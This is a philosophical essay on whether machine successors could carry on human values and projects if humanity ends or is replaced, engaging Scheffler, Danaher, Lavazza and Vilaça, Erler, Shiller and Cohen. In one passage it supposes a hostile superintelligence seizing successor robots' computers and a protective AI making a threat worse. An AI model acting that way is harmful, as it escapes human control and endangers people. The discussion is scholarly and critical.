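Danaher thinks some collective afterlives are better than others. Following Metz, he connects great meaning in life with the pursuit of the good, the true and the beautiful, and he thinks we have reason to want successors who will pursue these things well. Our children can pursue them, but they get ill, distracted and tired. Artificial offspring could have better minds and stronger wills, and could work without tiring.

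Machines would also find it easier to leave the Earth, which the Sun will eventually destroy. Humans need oxygen, water, food and a delicately balanced climate, radiation harms us, and we don't live long enough to travel between stars. Danaher thinks machines could overcome all of these limitations more easily than our biological descendants could. They might carry on our projects until the end of the universe, or forever if it has no end.

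Such a long future may not make our lives more meaningful. Kauppinen thinks that after enough generations, further ones add nothing to the point of an activity. Danaher acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether finitude undermines meaning, so he recommends hedging by favouring projects that try to overcome it. He argues that we might be wrong to think finitude doesn't matter, and that trying to overcome it has "no apparent cost".

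But later in the paper he discusses several downsides, including that the money could relieve suffering now and that machines cleverer than us might be dangerous. He replies that societies already waste resources on things like social media apps, and that we can proceed with care. The first reply is weak, since one wasteful project does not excuse another, though he adds that the artificial offspring would be worth paying for if his argument succeeds. Given these downsides, however, the hedging argument requires an estimate of how likely finitude is to matter, and how much, which he doesn't give.

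A sturdier successor might also care less about what we care about. Danaher raises this worry about intelligence in a footnote, where he says that the offspring's abilities should be within the human range or only slightly beyond it, because drastically different beings might lose interest in our projects. Bodily differences could have the same effect. Someone who never tires and expects to live for a million years may have little interest in songs about growing old, even if she is no more intelligent than we are.

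One alternative is to make humans sturdier, but Danaher argues that sufficiently enhanced humans would also count as artificial offspring, because human skill would have produced them. He also thinks it would be safer to start from scratch. Enhancements have to fit into a body that evolved over a very long time and that we don't fully understand, and mistakes would harm the people we were trying to improve.

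The answer about safety is sensible, at least for early experiments, though a badly designed machine might suffer too. The claim that enhanced humans would be artificial offspring is less helpful. Enhanced humans could have human parents and grandparents and grow up in the same families as everyone else. Someone attached to humanity because of its history would have reason to prefer them to machines, even if both were equally artificial by Danaher's definition.

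Another problem for Danaher's argument is that nobody yet knows how to make such offspring. He suggests that they may be closer than we think, since computing has advanced so quickly. He adds that it would be enough for humanity to be committed to making them and likely to succeed, even if we do not live to see them. This seems right, because a cancer researcher can find her work worthwhile without expecting to see the cure.

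### Avoiding the burdens of procreation

Danaher thinks artificial offspring would also avoid some of the ethical problems of having children. Human reproduction usually depends on a sexual relationship between two people, which raises questions about consent. The philosopher Christine Overall emphasises that women bear most of the burden. Children may have painful genetic disorders, or parents who neglect them. Nobody would have to gestate machines, and they could begin life as adults who did not depend on parents.

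Danaher also discusses David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar relies partly on a supposed asymmetry, in which someone who creates a child is responsible for the bad things in its life but gets no credit for the good ones. He also claims that our lives contain much more suffering than we realise. Danaher knows that most philosophers resist these arguments, but he again recommends hedging in case Benatar is right. Designers could spare artificial offspring from hunger and cold. They could even replace pain with an internal alarm that detected damage without hurting. The offspring might live indefinitely, or at least die without suffering.

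These would be real benefits, but they support Danaher's argument less than one might expect. If people kept having human children, women would still bear the burdens of pregnancy, as he more or less concedes. Machines would also have problems. Lal has no genes, but she still dies young because of a mistake in her design, and her maker is more directly responsible for it than most parents are for a child's illness.

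Starting life as an adult has disadvantages too. Parents pass on much of their culture to their children while raising them, and many people value this as much as anything else they do. Offspring that never needed raising would be more like adult immigrants than children. This would matter to someone who looks forward to teaching a child her grandmother's songs, though it might not matter to a philosopher who wants readers.

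### Must artificial offspring be conscious?

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Danaher grants that it is probably valuable for future generations to have, but he does not think it gives us a reason to prefer human generations. Artificial sentience may be possible, and we can never be certain that other humans are sentient either. They could be what philosophers call zombies, who behave exactly as we do but experience nothing. In practice we judge whether people are sentient by analogy with ourselves and by how they behave. He thinks that if machines behaved in the same way, we should conclude that they are sentient too. He responds similarly to the objection that machines would not be persons.

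This reply puts too much weight on behaviour. We have evidence beyond behaviour that other people are sentient, since they have brains like ours and came into existence in the same way. A machine might lack both similarities. Its makers would also be trying to make it behave like us, and they might succeed whether or not it felt anything. For example, a machine that had learned to talk from human writing would probably describe grief convincingly, because people do.

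Danaher's suggestion about pain makes the difficulty worse. A machine with a painless alarm might pull its hand out of a fire as quickly as we would, so behaviour that accompanies an experience in us could occur in a machine without that experience. Its behaviour at a concert might then be no better evidence that it enjoyed the music.

Valuing something in Scheffler's sense requires emotional vulnerability, so offspring without feelings could not value anything in his sense. Danaher comes close to accepting this when he remarks in a footnote that Data may need his emotion chip, which gives him feelings, to share our values. An unfeeling machine might classify friendships as valuable and act to protect them, but their failure would not matter to it. Anyone who wants valuing to continue would therefore have reason to insist that the offspring be sentient.

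Other attachments may be less demanding. Someone who loves mathematics might take some comfort in unconscious machines proving the theorems she had hoped to prove, though she would probably take more if somebody understood the proofs. The safest policy would be to keep human beings around as well, so that someone could still listen to our music if we had wrongly judged the machines to be sentient.

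### Bodies and vulnerability

Some researchers into embodied cognition hold that our bodies shape how we understand the world. Beings with very different bodies might therefore come to have different values, however carefully we designed them. Danaher replies that we could give machines bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He also doubts that the most important projects, mainly seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering, have much to do with biology. Even if machines lost some values that depend on having a body like ours, they might compensate by completing projects that are beyond us.

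This reply looks better than it is because of the projects it chooses as examples. Few people would deny that a machine could seek knowledge, but people who love cooking have reason to want successors who eat. Relieving suffering is also an odd example. If the offspring felt no pain, they could relieve only the suffering of humans and other animals, so the project would depend on others being vulnerable.

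Danaher also considers the objection that vulnerability is part of why we value things at all. Some philosophers think the special good of being a parent depends on how much a child needs its parents. Scheffler argues that many of our values make sense only for beings whose lives are in danger. Danaher answers that artificial offspring would still be vulnerable to violence, accidents and loss of power, and might at first depend on others.

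I find this convincing if the difference is moderate. Vaccines have protected many people from diseases that terrified their grandparents, and those people still understand what courage is. But Danaher cannot say both that the offspring would be almost indestructible and that they would know danger as we do. They can be sturdier than we are, but not so sturdy that the values are lost.

### The caregiver robots

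One passage in Scheffler's lectures might seem to settle whether robots could be satisfactory successors. In it, he is replying to the objection that people in the infertile world would despair only because they dreaded old age. The objection applies to older people too, since the youngest might be less willing to support their elders, who might then do less for people older still.

Scheffler replies that if this were the whole explanation, "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" could solve the problem, and people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. He does not find this believable. He first thought the robots he was describing were science fiction, but in a footnote he cites news reports about robotic nurses.

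In her Bioethics Today post, the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby is right that Scheffler did not think these robots would suffice. But he would presumably also have said that a generous pension would not suffice. Nothing in the passage implies that the robots are persons, so it does not settle whether robot successors would be enough.

Scheffler's footnote about a new species of persons is more relevant. If our reaction to newcomers depends partly on how their history relates to ours, artificial offspring would have an advantage, because they would owe their existence to us and might have learned from us.

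Machine offspring might also answer Scheffler's doubt about whether newcomers could give us a personalized relation to the future. He thinks this relation comes partly from friends and relatives who outlive us. If I die before my friends, I can picture the world after my death by imagining I have rejoined them. Many people also find it comforting that somebody will remember them. A machine that had worked with me for thirty years could miss me and tell others about me, if it had the right feelings. Danaher says such relationships with humans are perhaps an advantage but not a requirement. For someone with Scheffler's attachments, however, they may matter more than a machine's ability to survive cosmic rays.

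### Recognition and shared values

Blumenthal-Barby's later paper, *What Sort of Collective Afterlife Matters and How* (2016), is about what sort of successors we need. She thinks the afterlife conjecture has some merit, but that Scheffler has misidentified why the collective afterlife matters. Altshuler's *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020) cites her for the view that the collective afterlife supports our sense that life has meaning more than it supports our ability to value things. It also makes death less frightening by assuring us that what we value will continue.

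Blumenthal-Barby argues that our successors must recognise our existence, reasons, values and contributions, and must also value things similar to those we value. She denies that they have to be human.

These conditions are independent. Historians can understand why the Aztecs practised human sacrifice without sharing their values, and aliens on a distant planet might love music and mathematics without having heard of us. Kauppinen's Reset Event, in which later humans inherit none of our culture, suggests that such aliens would not be much consolation.

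It is less clear that anyone has to recognise us as individuals. Altshuler discusses the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who argued in 1961 that nuclear war would deprive us of a kind of immortality by destroying everything people hoped to leave behind. Morgenthau thought a person might at best live on in works that others knew to be his, but that living on anonymously would still give some satisfaction. A stonemason can be proud of a cathedral without expecting visitors to learn her name. It may be enough if visitors know that people built it, and care about some of what the builders cared about.

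Machines could meet both conditions, and might remember far more about us than our descendants would. But we might not value their attention very much if we had simply programmed it. Altshuler describes the existentialist philosopher Simone de Beauvoir's argument that any project is directed toward other people who may take it up. Those people have to be free, so they may also ignore the project or use it in ways we would dislike. A rabbi hopes that his students will continue to study the Talmud, but he does not want to force them.

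Danaher suggests designing machine offspring to be tireless in carrying on our projects. This is awkward on this view, because the more certain the makers are that their machines will carry on the projects, the less the machines' doing so seems like a free response. Human parents also try to shape their children's values, and a maker could follow their example by teaching a machine to love philosophy and then letting it decide that philosophy is a waste of time. Such a machine would be a better reader, though we could rely on it less for a collective afterlife.

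### Altshuler on surviving through others

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler argues that we should care about more than a human afterlife. He reaches this conclusion by asking why the collective afterlife matters to us. Scheffler thinks that, in some respects, we care more about future strangers than about our own survival. Altshuler replies that this comparison is unfair because our projects are already adapted to the fact that we will die. To make it fair, we would have to imagine how immortals with ambitions such as watching every star burn out would react if they suddenly became mortal. Since we can do so little in one lifetime, it makes sense for us to choose projects that others can continue.

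He then makes the stronger claim that the collective afterlife itself offers us a humble form of personal survival. People want to leave traces behind, such as children, works of art and memories. Robert Nozick observed that hair samples and nail clippings would not satisfy this desire. He thought we want others to know that a trace comes from us and expresses something important about us. Altshuler thinks it matters more that the trace expresses who we are than that people know whose it is.

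Altshuler uses Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity to explain how the traces we leave could help us to survive. On this theory, a chain of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, connects me to my future self. My death breaks the most direct connections, but others remain, because people may remember my life or have thoughts that mine influenced. So if survival is a matter of degree, I survive a little. Altshuler adds that even if the theory is false, the wish to leave traces may explain why we care about later generations.

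In the infertile world, humans would leave few traces that anyone could understand, but other animals would carry on. Altshuler says that saving the African rhino would be futile if an asteroid were about to destroy the planet, but might become more urgent if only humans were dying out. The rhinos would not remember us, and their experiences would not respond to anything distinctive about ours. He calls their survival a weak replacement for a human afterlife, but the next best thing. He concludes that we should care more about the species our survival threatens.

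Altshuler extends his view beyond humanity to rhinos, but he does not apply it to artificial offspring. By his own standards, though, machines could do much better than rhinos, since they could read what we had written and develop our ideas further. In his 2020 chapter, he even says that a robotic body given many of his old memories would be good enough to count as his survival. The machines would probably have to be conscious, since he thinks we survive through our traces only if they produce further experiences.

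However, the rhinos may be a better example of attachment than of survival. Someone who loves rhinos wants them to live because they are rhinos, whether or not they are connected to her thoughts. This reason does not extend to machines. The example also shows how a person could be attached to humanity without hoping to survive through it, as Scheffler would insist.

Altshuler's account of how cultures change is more encouraging for artificial offspring. He thinks that if our culture died out and an unrelated one replaced it, we would lose most of what we want from later generations, even if the new culture's members were human. But immigrants and their hosts usually merge their cultures gradually, and newcomers can use and build on what was already there. Machines that joined a human society a few at a time might do the same.

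### What attachment would favour

For people whose reasons are mainly reasons of interest, artificial offspring could be excellent successors. They could read our books and finish our research, and they would want safe bridges if their bodies were heavy and breakable. But human successors could do all this too, so these people should think of the machines mainly as insurance against human extinction. They would have a stronger reason to build the machines if they expected them to last much longer than human successors and their own projects needed the extra time.

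Reasons of valuation favour artificial offspring only if the offspring have feelings and learn the particular practices that we value. A family that keeps Passover might teach the customs to a machine that lived with them, and it might come to love the evening as they do. A machine built as an adult, already knowing every prayer, would be a less obvious heir to the tradition. Whether it counted as one would depend largely on whether it went on to celebrate sincerely with others.

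Love of humanity gives no direct reason to favour artificial offspring, because they are not human. Someone who loves humanity could still admire them as a remarkable human achievement without wanting them to replace humanity, just as parents who are proud of what their daughter has built do not want it to survive in her place.

Reasons of reciprocity are more promising, because the mutual dependence Scheffler describes could hold between us and machines. The machines would depend on us even for their characters. If we relied on them to carry on our work, we would have a reason to look after them in return.

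This relationship could easily go wrong. Danaher considers the worry that people would treat manufactured beings as products or servants. He replies that how someone came into existence should not affect her moral status, and that people do not treat children born through fertility treatment as inferior. He also hopes that machines with superior abilities would not look down on us, citing the progress that disabled people have made towards equality. These are better reasons to think that both sides should treat each other as equals than to think that they would, especially since children born through fertility treatment are human and are not sold as servants.

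All these reasons apply before any artificial offspring exist. Nobody can be attached to particular machines at that stage, so attachment gives us a reason to create them only through our attachment to other things we already value. Once the machines existed, people could become attached to the machines themselves. A woman who had brought up a machine daughter would want her to have a long and happy life, and might not care whether she was the best way to continue mathematics. Her neighbours could recognise that the daughter mattered without sharing the mother's special reasons, and some of them might still hope for human grandchildren.

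## Machines built because humans cannot be saved

Suppose the Earth is about to become uninhabitable and everyone knows that no human will survive, but there is still time to build machines that could. The neighbours who still hoped for human grandchildren would have to give up that hope. The choice would then be between machine successors and none, so nobody could object that the machines would take a place humans might have had.

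If humans cannot be saved, someone attached to humanity could have no objection to machine successors but still have no reason to build them. Similarly, if a fire destroys the family rug, a new rug can no longer displace it, but the owner may still see no reason to buy one. She might have a reason if a weaver could copy the old pattern, or if the family liked to sit on a rug and tell stories.

Some people who oppose replacing humanity would still accept machine successors if humans could not be saved. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, defends a preference for one's own kind, which it compares to the preference for one's own family. But it grants that a worthy AI successor is worth attempting if human extinction is nearly inevitable. A preference for one's own kind explains why someone would oppose replacement, but not why they would make this exception,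 since the machines would not be our kind. The exception needs another reason, either beneficence or an attachment to something besides our species.

### Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal

In 2024, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that we create robots to succeed us if Earth can no longer support carbon-based life. They defended the idea in replies to two critics. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), their reply to Walter Glannon, they explain that people would give an AI system as much knowledge as possible, together with behavioural dispositions typical of humans. They are not proposing mind uploading, which they think would be too difficult.

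Lavazza and Vilaça want the robots to have the dispositions best suited to preserving the value of human beings, so the robots would start without some of our selfishness, aggression and cognitive biases. Because people disagree about which traits are best, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest choosing them with machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. They hope this would make the selection more effective and less controversial. The robots would also need some freedom to adapt to one another and to a planet where no human could live, and nobody could predict what sort of society they would develop.

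In their reply to Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça do not say what data the algorithm would learn from, or how it would tell a good trait from a bad one. Suppose half of humanity puts loyalty to family above fairness to strangers, and the other half disagrees. An algorithm could find a mixture that few people would hate, but people would still have to decide whether they wanted a mixture. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that the selection would rest on human concepts and that there is no objective "view from nowhere". The algorithm might usefully show people where they already agree, but it could not settle their disagreements.

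The selection might also remove things that people are attached to. A robot that had no idea what jealousy was like might be a pleasant neighbour but struggle to understand *Othello*. Anyone who wanted our successors to inherit human literature would have to ask the designers to leave in some of our faults, or at least a good understanding of them.

Lavazza and Vilaça are unsure whether the robots would be categorically different from us. They cite an experiment in which Mei and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 a personality questionnaire and tests of trust, fairness, cooperation and attitudes to risk. It behaved much like randomly sampled people from many countries. This is weak evidence that the robots would be like us, because a machine can play a game of trust the way people do and still not mind being betrayed.

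They do not assume that the robots would be sentient. They accept that many people tie intrinsic value to sentience, but argue that non-sentient robots could still have instrumental value. Such robots could be "active witnesses" to the valuable things humans had done. The robots might also bring back conscious life, either by working out how to make machines conscious or by repeating and speeding up the natural processes that produced it on Earth.

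The robots' value as witnesses seems to depend on whether they bring back conscious life. A thing has instrumental value only if it leads to something else of value, and it is hard to see what good their testimony would do if no conscious being ever existed again. If the robots succeeded, someone might one day enjoy learning from them who wrote *Middlemarch*.

### Erler's objections

Hans Moravec thought it might be desirable for machines to replace us. Erler (2024) points out in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that Lavazza and Vilaça, by contrast, propose their robots only as insurance against catastrophe. He still worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. But he grants that prevention might fail, so having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible.

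Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can work on prevention and on successors at the same time. They deny that human imperfection justifies creating the robots to hasten our end. They see nothing ethically attractive in simply bringing posthumans into existence, especially if this endangers human lives, and they call human extinction the worst-case scenario.

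Preventing extinction and building robots to succeed us may be compatible, but they compete for money and engineers. If extinction were certain, spending on prevention would be pointless. But nobody could build the robots after extinction, so people would probably have to start on them while humans might still be saved.

Suppose that human survival is worth 1 to someone, an empty world is worth 0, and machine successors are worth *s*. Humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Moving some engineers to the robots would lower this to 89 per cent, and the robots would work in half the cases in which humans died out. Without the robots, the expected value is 0.9. With them it is

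0.89 + (0.11 × 0.5 × *s*) = 0.89 + 0.055*s*,

which is higher if *s* is more than about 0.18. The numbers are invented, and few people could say what *s* is for them. But someone could think the robots a very poor substitute for humans and still want the insurance, as long as she did not think them almost worthless.

Erler also doubts that robot successors would insure against extinction by a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Such a system might take over the robots' computers for its own purposes. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might resist it if they were ready in time. Erler answers that people could build such a network only if they had already learned to make AI safe. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the project could then presumably protect humans from the hostile one, so nobody would need successors.

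This objection doesn't apply to a pandemic or a ruined climate. Even against a hostile AI, robots may be easier to protect than people, since a virus that kills humans would not harm a robot and engineers could hide copies of the robot's software in many places. Lavazza and Vilaça instead reply that an AI designed to save us could also go wrong, for example by identifying a threat and making it more destructive. That is a sensible warning about relying on AI for prevention, but it is no reason to expect the successors to be any safer.

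Finally, Erler doubts that many of us would want the kind of survival this insurance might provide. He allows that we might survive our own extinction as unconscious "AI zombies" if functionalists are right about beliefs and memories and the psychological approach is right about what we are. But he asks whether you would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did, even if you became a superb pianist and finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

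He has similar doubts about machines that would not be any of us. He imagines a world in which systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observers. He concludes that our reasons to create successors would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept much of this. They agree that a perfect zombie, which carried out its orders blindly, would not preserve the value that human beings have, and they connect value "in the full sense" with consciousness. Their robots would be worth making partly because they might lead to conscious life. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine electronics with brain organoids, which are small, lab-grown models of the human brain. These hybrids would contain living human cells, but someone who loves humanity would probably find little of it in those cells.

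The sleepwalker example combines two losses, since the novelist would experience nothing and no one would ever read her book. If other people could read it, she might be delighted for her sleepwalking self to finish it, even if she didn't want the extra years for her own sake. Her attachment to the novel gives her a reason to want it finished, but much of that reason disappears if there will never be another reader.

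### Keeping a practice alive and keeping a record of it

A village might have its own style of fiddle music. Children learn the tunes from older players, who correct their bowing and criticize their taste, and everyone dances. If the villagers were about to die out, they could leave several things behind.

| What remains | Do the old tunes survive? | Do players develop the music? | Does anyone enjoy it? |
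|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings in a sealed vault | Yes | No | No |
| Machines that replay the recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Unconscious machines that teach one another and invent new tunes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Conscious machines that do the same and love the music | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

The vault and the replaying machines keep a record. Adding loudspeakers does not bring the practice back, because nobody is learning to play or trying to play well. Scheffler defines traditions as human practices, so read literally, his definition means no machine could continue one. But unlike a vault, machines that loved the music could still be its custodians.

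The unconscious players are harder to classify. They have teachers, pupils and new tunes, so they are doing more than keeping a record. But the villagers played for pleasure and so that people could dance, and none of these machines enjoys music. Human players also drop variations that sound dreadful. If no one can hear which ones do, the style might be unrecognisable after a thousand years. The machines could follow rules based on what humans used to like, but they would then be closer to an elaborate record.

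If conscious beings might arrive later, a vault of accurate recordings could be more useful to them than the unconscious players. They could learn the tunes from the recordings and revive the practice, as people have revived crafts from old manuals. So a record can be worth keeping even though it is not what the villagers mainly wanted to preserve.

According to *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), a blogger's summary of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's commentary on Scheffler, she thinks that when we imagine doomsday, the end of valuing and of acting on reasons dismays us more than the loss of particular things we value. We can accept that values change, but under doomsday valuable things disappear for no reason or for bad ones. She would be less troubled if a later rational species appreciated what we had valued and why, even if every human had died. The conscious fiddlers would meet this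 condition if they knew where their music came from. The unconscious ones could correctly describe what we valued, but they would not appreciate it.

### Which of the four reasons favour the machines?

Reasons of valuation favour conscious machines that learn our practices, as they did with Danaher's artificial offspring. They are more urgent here because no human fiddlers will be left to keep fiddle music going. If the machines would be unconscious, people who value the music have a reason to make good recordings, and a weaker reason to build machines that could look after the recordings in case someone hears them one day.

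Reasons of interest may be strongest for the people who build the machines. Kauppinen thinks the last generation could not flourish as we can at our best, because it would have nobody to work for. The builders would have someone to work for, at least if the machines could benefit from their work. A philosopher could write for the machines, and a music teacher could teach them. Scheffler observes that people make wills largely to extend their agency beyond death and help sustain what matters to them. Conscious machines, unlike a vault, could be heirs in this sense.

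Love of humanity gives no direct reason to favour artificial offspring while humans can continue, but it may give one once humanity cannot be saved. Scheffler notes that bereaved people often feel a powerful need not to forget the person they have lost. Someone who loves humanity and knows it is about to end could likewise want somebody to remember it, and machines could do so. They would not be humanity, but a widow's memories are not her husband either, and she would still be sorry if nobody remembered him.

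This reason more clearly supports building machines that remember us than building machines that resemble us. A widow might treasure her husband's letters but be appalled by a robot with his voice and mannerisms. Some people might be similarly appalled by robots with typically human dispositions, particularly if a committee had removed the dispositions it found unattractive. Others might find the resemblance comforting. Bennett, who wanted animals descended from his own species, would probably think the adventure had ended whatever the robots were like, though he could still be glad that someone knew about it.

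Reciprocity also applies more clearly here. Without human successors, people's confidence in their work could depend heavily on the machines. If the machines were conscious, their makers would have a reason to do more for them than supply them with human works such as Shakespeare's plays. The machines would have to live on a ruined planet after everyone who had taught them was dead, and they might reasonably want projects of their own.

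A person moved only by beneficence would also prefer happy conscious machines to an empty Earth, but she would have no reason to care whether they kept up human practices such as playing the fiddle, unless doing so made them or others happier. Someone with the attachments Scheffler describes would want the machines to know something about us, and might choose machines that did over slightly happier ones that didn't.

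These reasons to build the machines do not depend on thinking them as good as humans, so they would not justify sacrificing a human to save a machine. If the engineers found that a few hundred people could survive in a shelter, but only with the power supply meant for the machines, love of humanity would favour saving the people.

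## Successors said to be better than us

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should make way for machines even if humanity could carry on, provided that the machines' lives would be much better than ours. Many others would accept machine successors only as a last resort. Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* mentions two earlier supporters of replacement, Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Shiller sets out his premises clearly, so readers can easily see which ones someone attached to humanity would have to reject.

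### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way, so the machines could fall in love or write novels about self-doubt. Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults. Humans age and fall ill, want things they cannot have, and treat one another cruelly. Shiller blames evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.

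His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We should make future generations much better off whenever the sacrifice for us is small by comparison, even if this changes who belongs to those generations.
2. We will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives.
3. The land, energy and effort that sustain humans would do more good if we spent them on these creatures.
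4. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.
5. So we should arrange for humanity to die out and devote our resources to the artificial creatures.

Shiller does not want anyone to be killed, forced to take part, or stopped from having children. People could choose to have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to replace ourselves, and says only that doing so would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should also replace all the other animals, because life in the wild involves so much suffering.

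He calls the first step the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it with the example of climate change. Large policies affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. A woman born in 2200 because we went on burning coal could not complain that we had made her worse off, since otherwise she would never have existed. Most of us think it would still be wrong to burn the coal for our own gain. So we seem to care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be.

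Someone might accept this and still deny that we have to make the future better than it would have been, since we usually distinguish between harming a person and failing to benefit her. But Shiller points out that when our choice determines who will exist, we do not lower any particular person's well-being. We can only choose between a future in which people live well and one in which other people live less well, and it is hard to see how choosing the worse future differs from failing to choose the better one. Shiller also notes that most policies do both good and harm in the long run, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

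This is a good argument for caring about the quality of future lives, and it does not depend on the Total View. Someone who sees no reason to create extra happy people could still want whoever exists to be as happy as possible.

Shiller also compares his principle with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life. But Savulescu's principle is about parents choosing among their own possible children. Suppose a couple would have moderately happy children and their neighbours would have very happy ones. Savulescu's principle does not imply that the couple should stay childless and give their savings to the neighbours. Shiller is asking humanity to do something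 similar for machines, unless he can show that they would be our children in the relevant sense.

The fourth step is more vulnerable. Shiller says the last humans need not feel lonely or despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. This would remove some of what makes the infertile world bleak, but someone who loved humanity could still grieve for it, just as someone with many friends can grieve for her sister. If Scheffler is right about how much we depend on humanity's future, we might lose a great deal.

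Shiller could answer that the sacrifice would still be small compared with the benefit, since he thinks every later generation would enjoy the advantages of a perpetual utopia. But then hardly any sacrifice would be too great. Being miserable until we died would also be a comparatively small sacrifice if it gave the next million generations much better lives. Few people would accept the principle in this form. The climate example doesn't support it either, because people who give up some economic gain to protect the climate can keep most of what they care about.

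The objections Shiller discusses are mostly about whether human lives are good enough. One is that our imperfections may give our lives depth. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. However, he thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have just the right amount of misery. He points out that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate financial stability later. He adds that if some imperfections, such as gambling problems or romantic insecurity, are good for us, we could build them into the machines.

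Some people might prefer to perfect humans. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, and perfected humans would still need a lot of food and space. Both replies may be correct, but a person can love humanity without believing that humans have the best possible lives. She may ask why she should give up something she loves merely because something better is available.

### Cohen on value and the things that have it

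G. A. Cohen's conservatism offers her an answer, although he died in 2009 and was not writing about machine successors. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends the bias towards existing valuable things from which Scheffler partly developed his own conservative disposition. Scheffler quotes an example in which you can either add something worth 5 to what you already have, at no cost, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. The total goes up by the same amount either way:

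10 − 5 = 5.

A utilitarian is therefore indifferent between the two options. Cohen is not, because the second option destroys something valuable.

Cohen explains this by distinguishing value from its bearers, the particular things that have it. In a passage quoted in Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), he imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue in order to produce a slightly better one. In his view, this person treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". She cares about beauty, but not about the particular statue that has it. Cohen knew that conservatives like him give up value in order to keep valuable things, and he called conservatism an expensive taste for that reason.

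Cohen thinks we can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with a family whose old dog, Jessie, is slow and arthritic. A friend offers them Sally, a cuter puppy who would play with the children more. If they put Jessie down to make room for Sally, they fail to value Jessie as a member of the family, and perhaps also as the dog she is. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, which contains Cohen's essay, he had a third ground for conservatism, that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them.

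In Shiller's proposal, however, nobody puts Jessie down. Everyone alive lives out a normal life, and the machines take the place of people not yet born. Those people would themselves have been replacements for the people alive now, and Pugh and colleagues even suggest that Cohen's bias could favour existing people over a new generation. So Cohen can object to Shiller only if humanity is itself an existing thing with value beyond that of its current members. This seems plausible by analogy with his attachment to All Souls College. If the college stopped electing fellows, it would end when the last one died, even though nobody had harmed any of them. Humanity could end in the same way if people stopped having children.

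Nebel doubts that respect for valuable things always requires us to keep them. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but gain another of hers that is just as valuable for the same reason. It isn't obvious that you have much to regret. You would also have no reason to keep a pleasant sensation if you could have a more pleasant one instead. If humanity mattered only because it contained happiness, Shiller would be right to favor replacing it with something happier. But Nebel thinks pleasure matters for the sake of the people who feel it, not that people matter because they contain pleasure.

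Scheffler agrees with much of this but bases the bias on our valuing things, so reasons to preserve a thing belong mainly to those attached to it. This explains why we treat sensations differently from statues. We enjoy a pleasant sensation without being attached to it, so we are happy to exchange it.

Nebel thinks this leaves something out. He does not value opera or Slavic literature himself, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear if he could easily prevent it. He thinks he should save opera even if opera lovers would come to love whatever replaced it and end up very slightly better off, so his reason doesn't seem to be only that he would be protecting them from a loss. If he is right, there could be reason to preserve humanity even if the machines were such good company that they made up for all the distress of the last humans.

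### How much better would a replacement have to be?

Cohen and Scheffler both accept that we may sometimes give up a valuable thing. Pugh and colleagues explain that, for Cohen, a valuable enough replacement can justify the loss, though we should still lament it. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, the family might be right to have her put down, but they should be sad about it. Scheffler says that other kinds of reasons, if strong enough, may outweigh our reasons to preserve what we value.

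It would be useful to know how much is sufficient. Let *h* be the value of humanity's future, *m* the value of the machines' future, and *k* the extra weight that a conservative gives to preserving something that already exists. She will keep humanity as long as

*k* × *h* > *m*.

A utilitarian sets *k* at 1. In Cohen's example, humanity is worth 5 and the machines are worth 10, so a conservative needs a *k* greater than 2 to refuse the exchange.

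Cohen would not have supplied a figure, since he warned readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. Harry (2007) quotes this warning in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, and partly disagrees with it while endorsing Cohen's basic message. Scheffler doesn't supply a figure either.

They probably couldn't, because *k* seems to depend on what we would be giving up. Someone might exchange her favourite mug for one twice as good, but most parents would not exchange their daughter for a child a thousand times as accomplished. Love for humanity is presumably more like love for a daughter than attachment to a mug.

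The reason for giving something up also matters. Parents who would never exchange their daughter might still accept that she should risk her life to save a city. Scheffler's mention of other kinds of reasons therefore suggests a partial answer. A conservative could refuse to give up humanity for more happiness or better science, but accept giving it up if humans could survive only by torturing someone else. She would still have to decide how much torture was enough to justify this, but she would not have to agree that any sufficiently large improvement justified replacing us.

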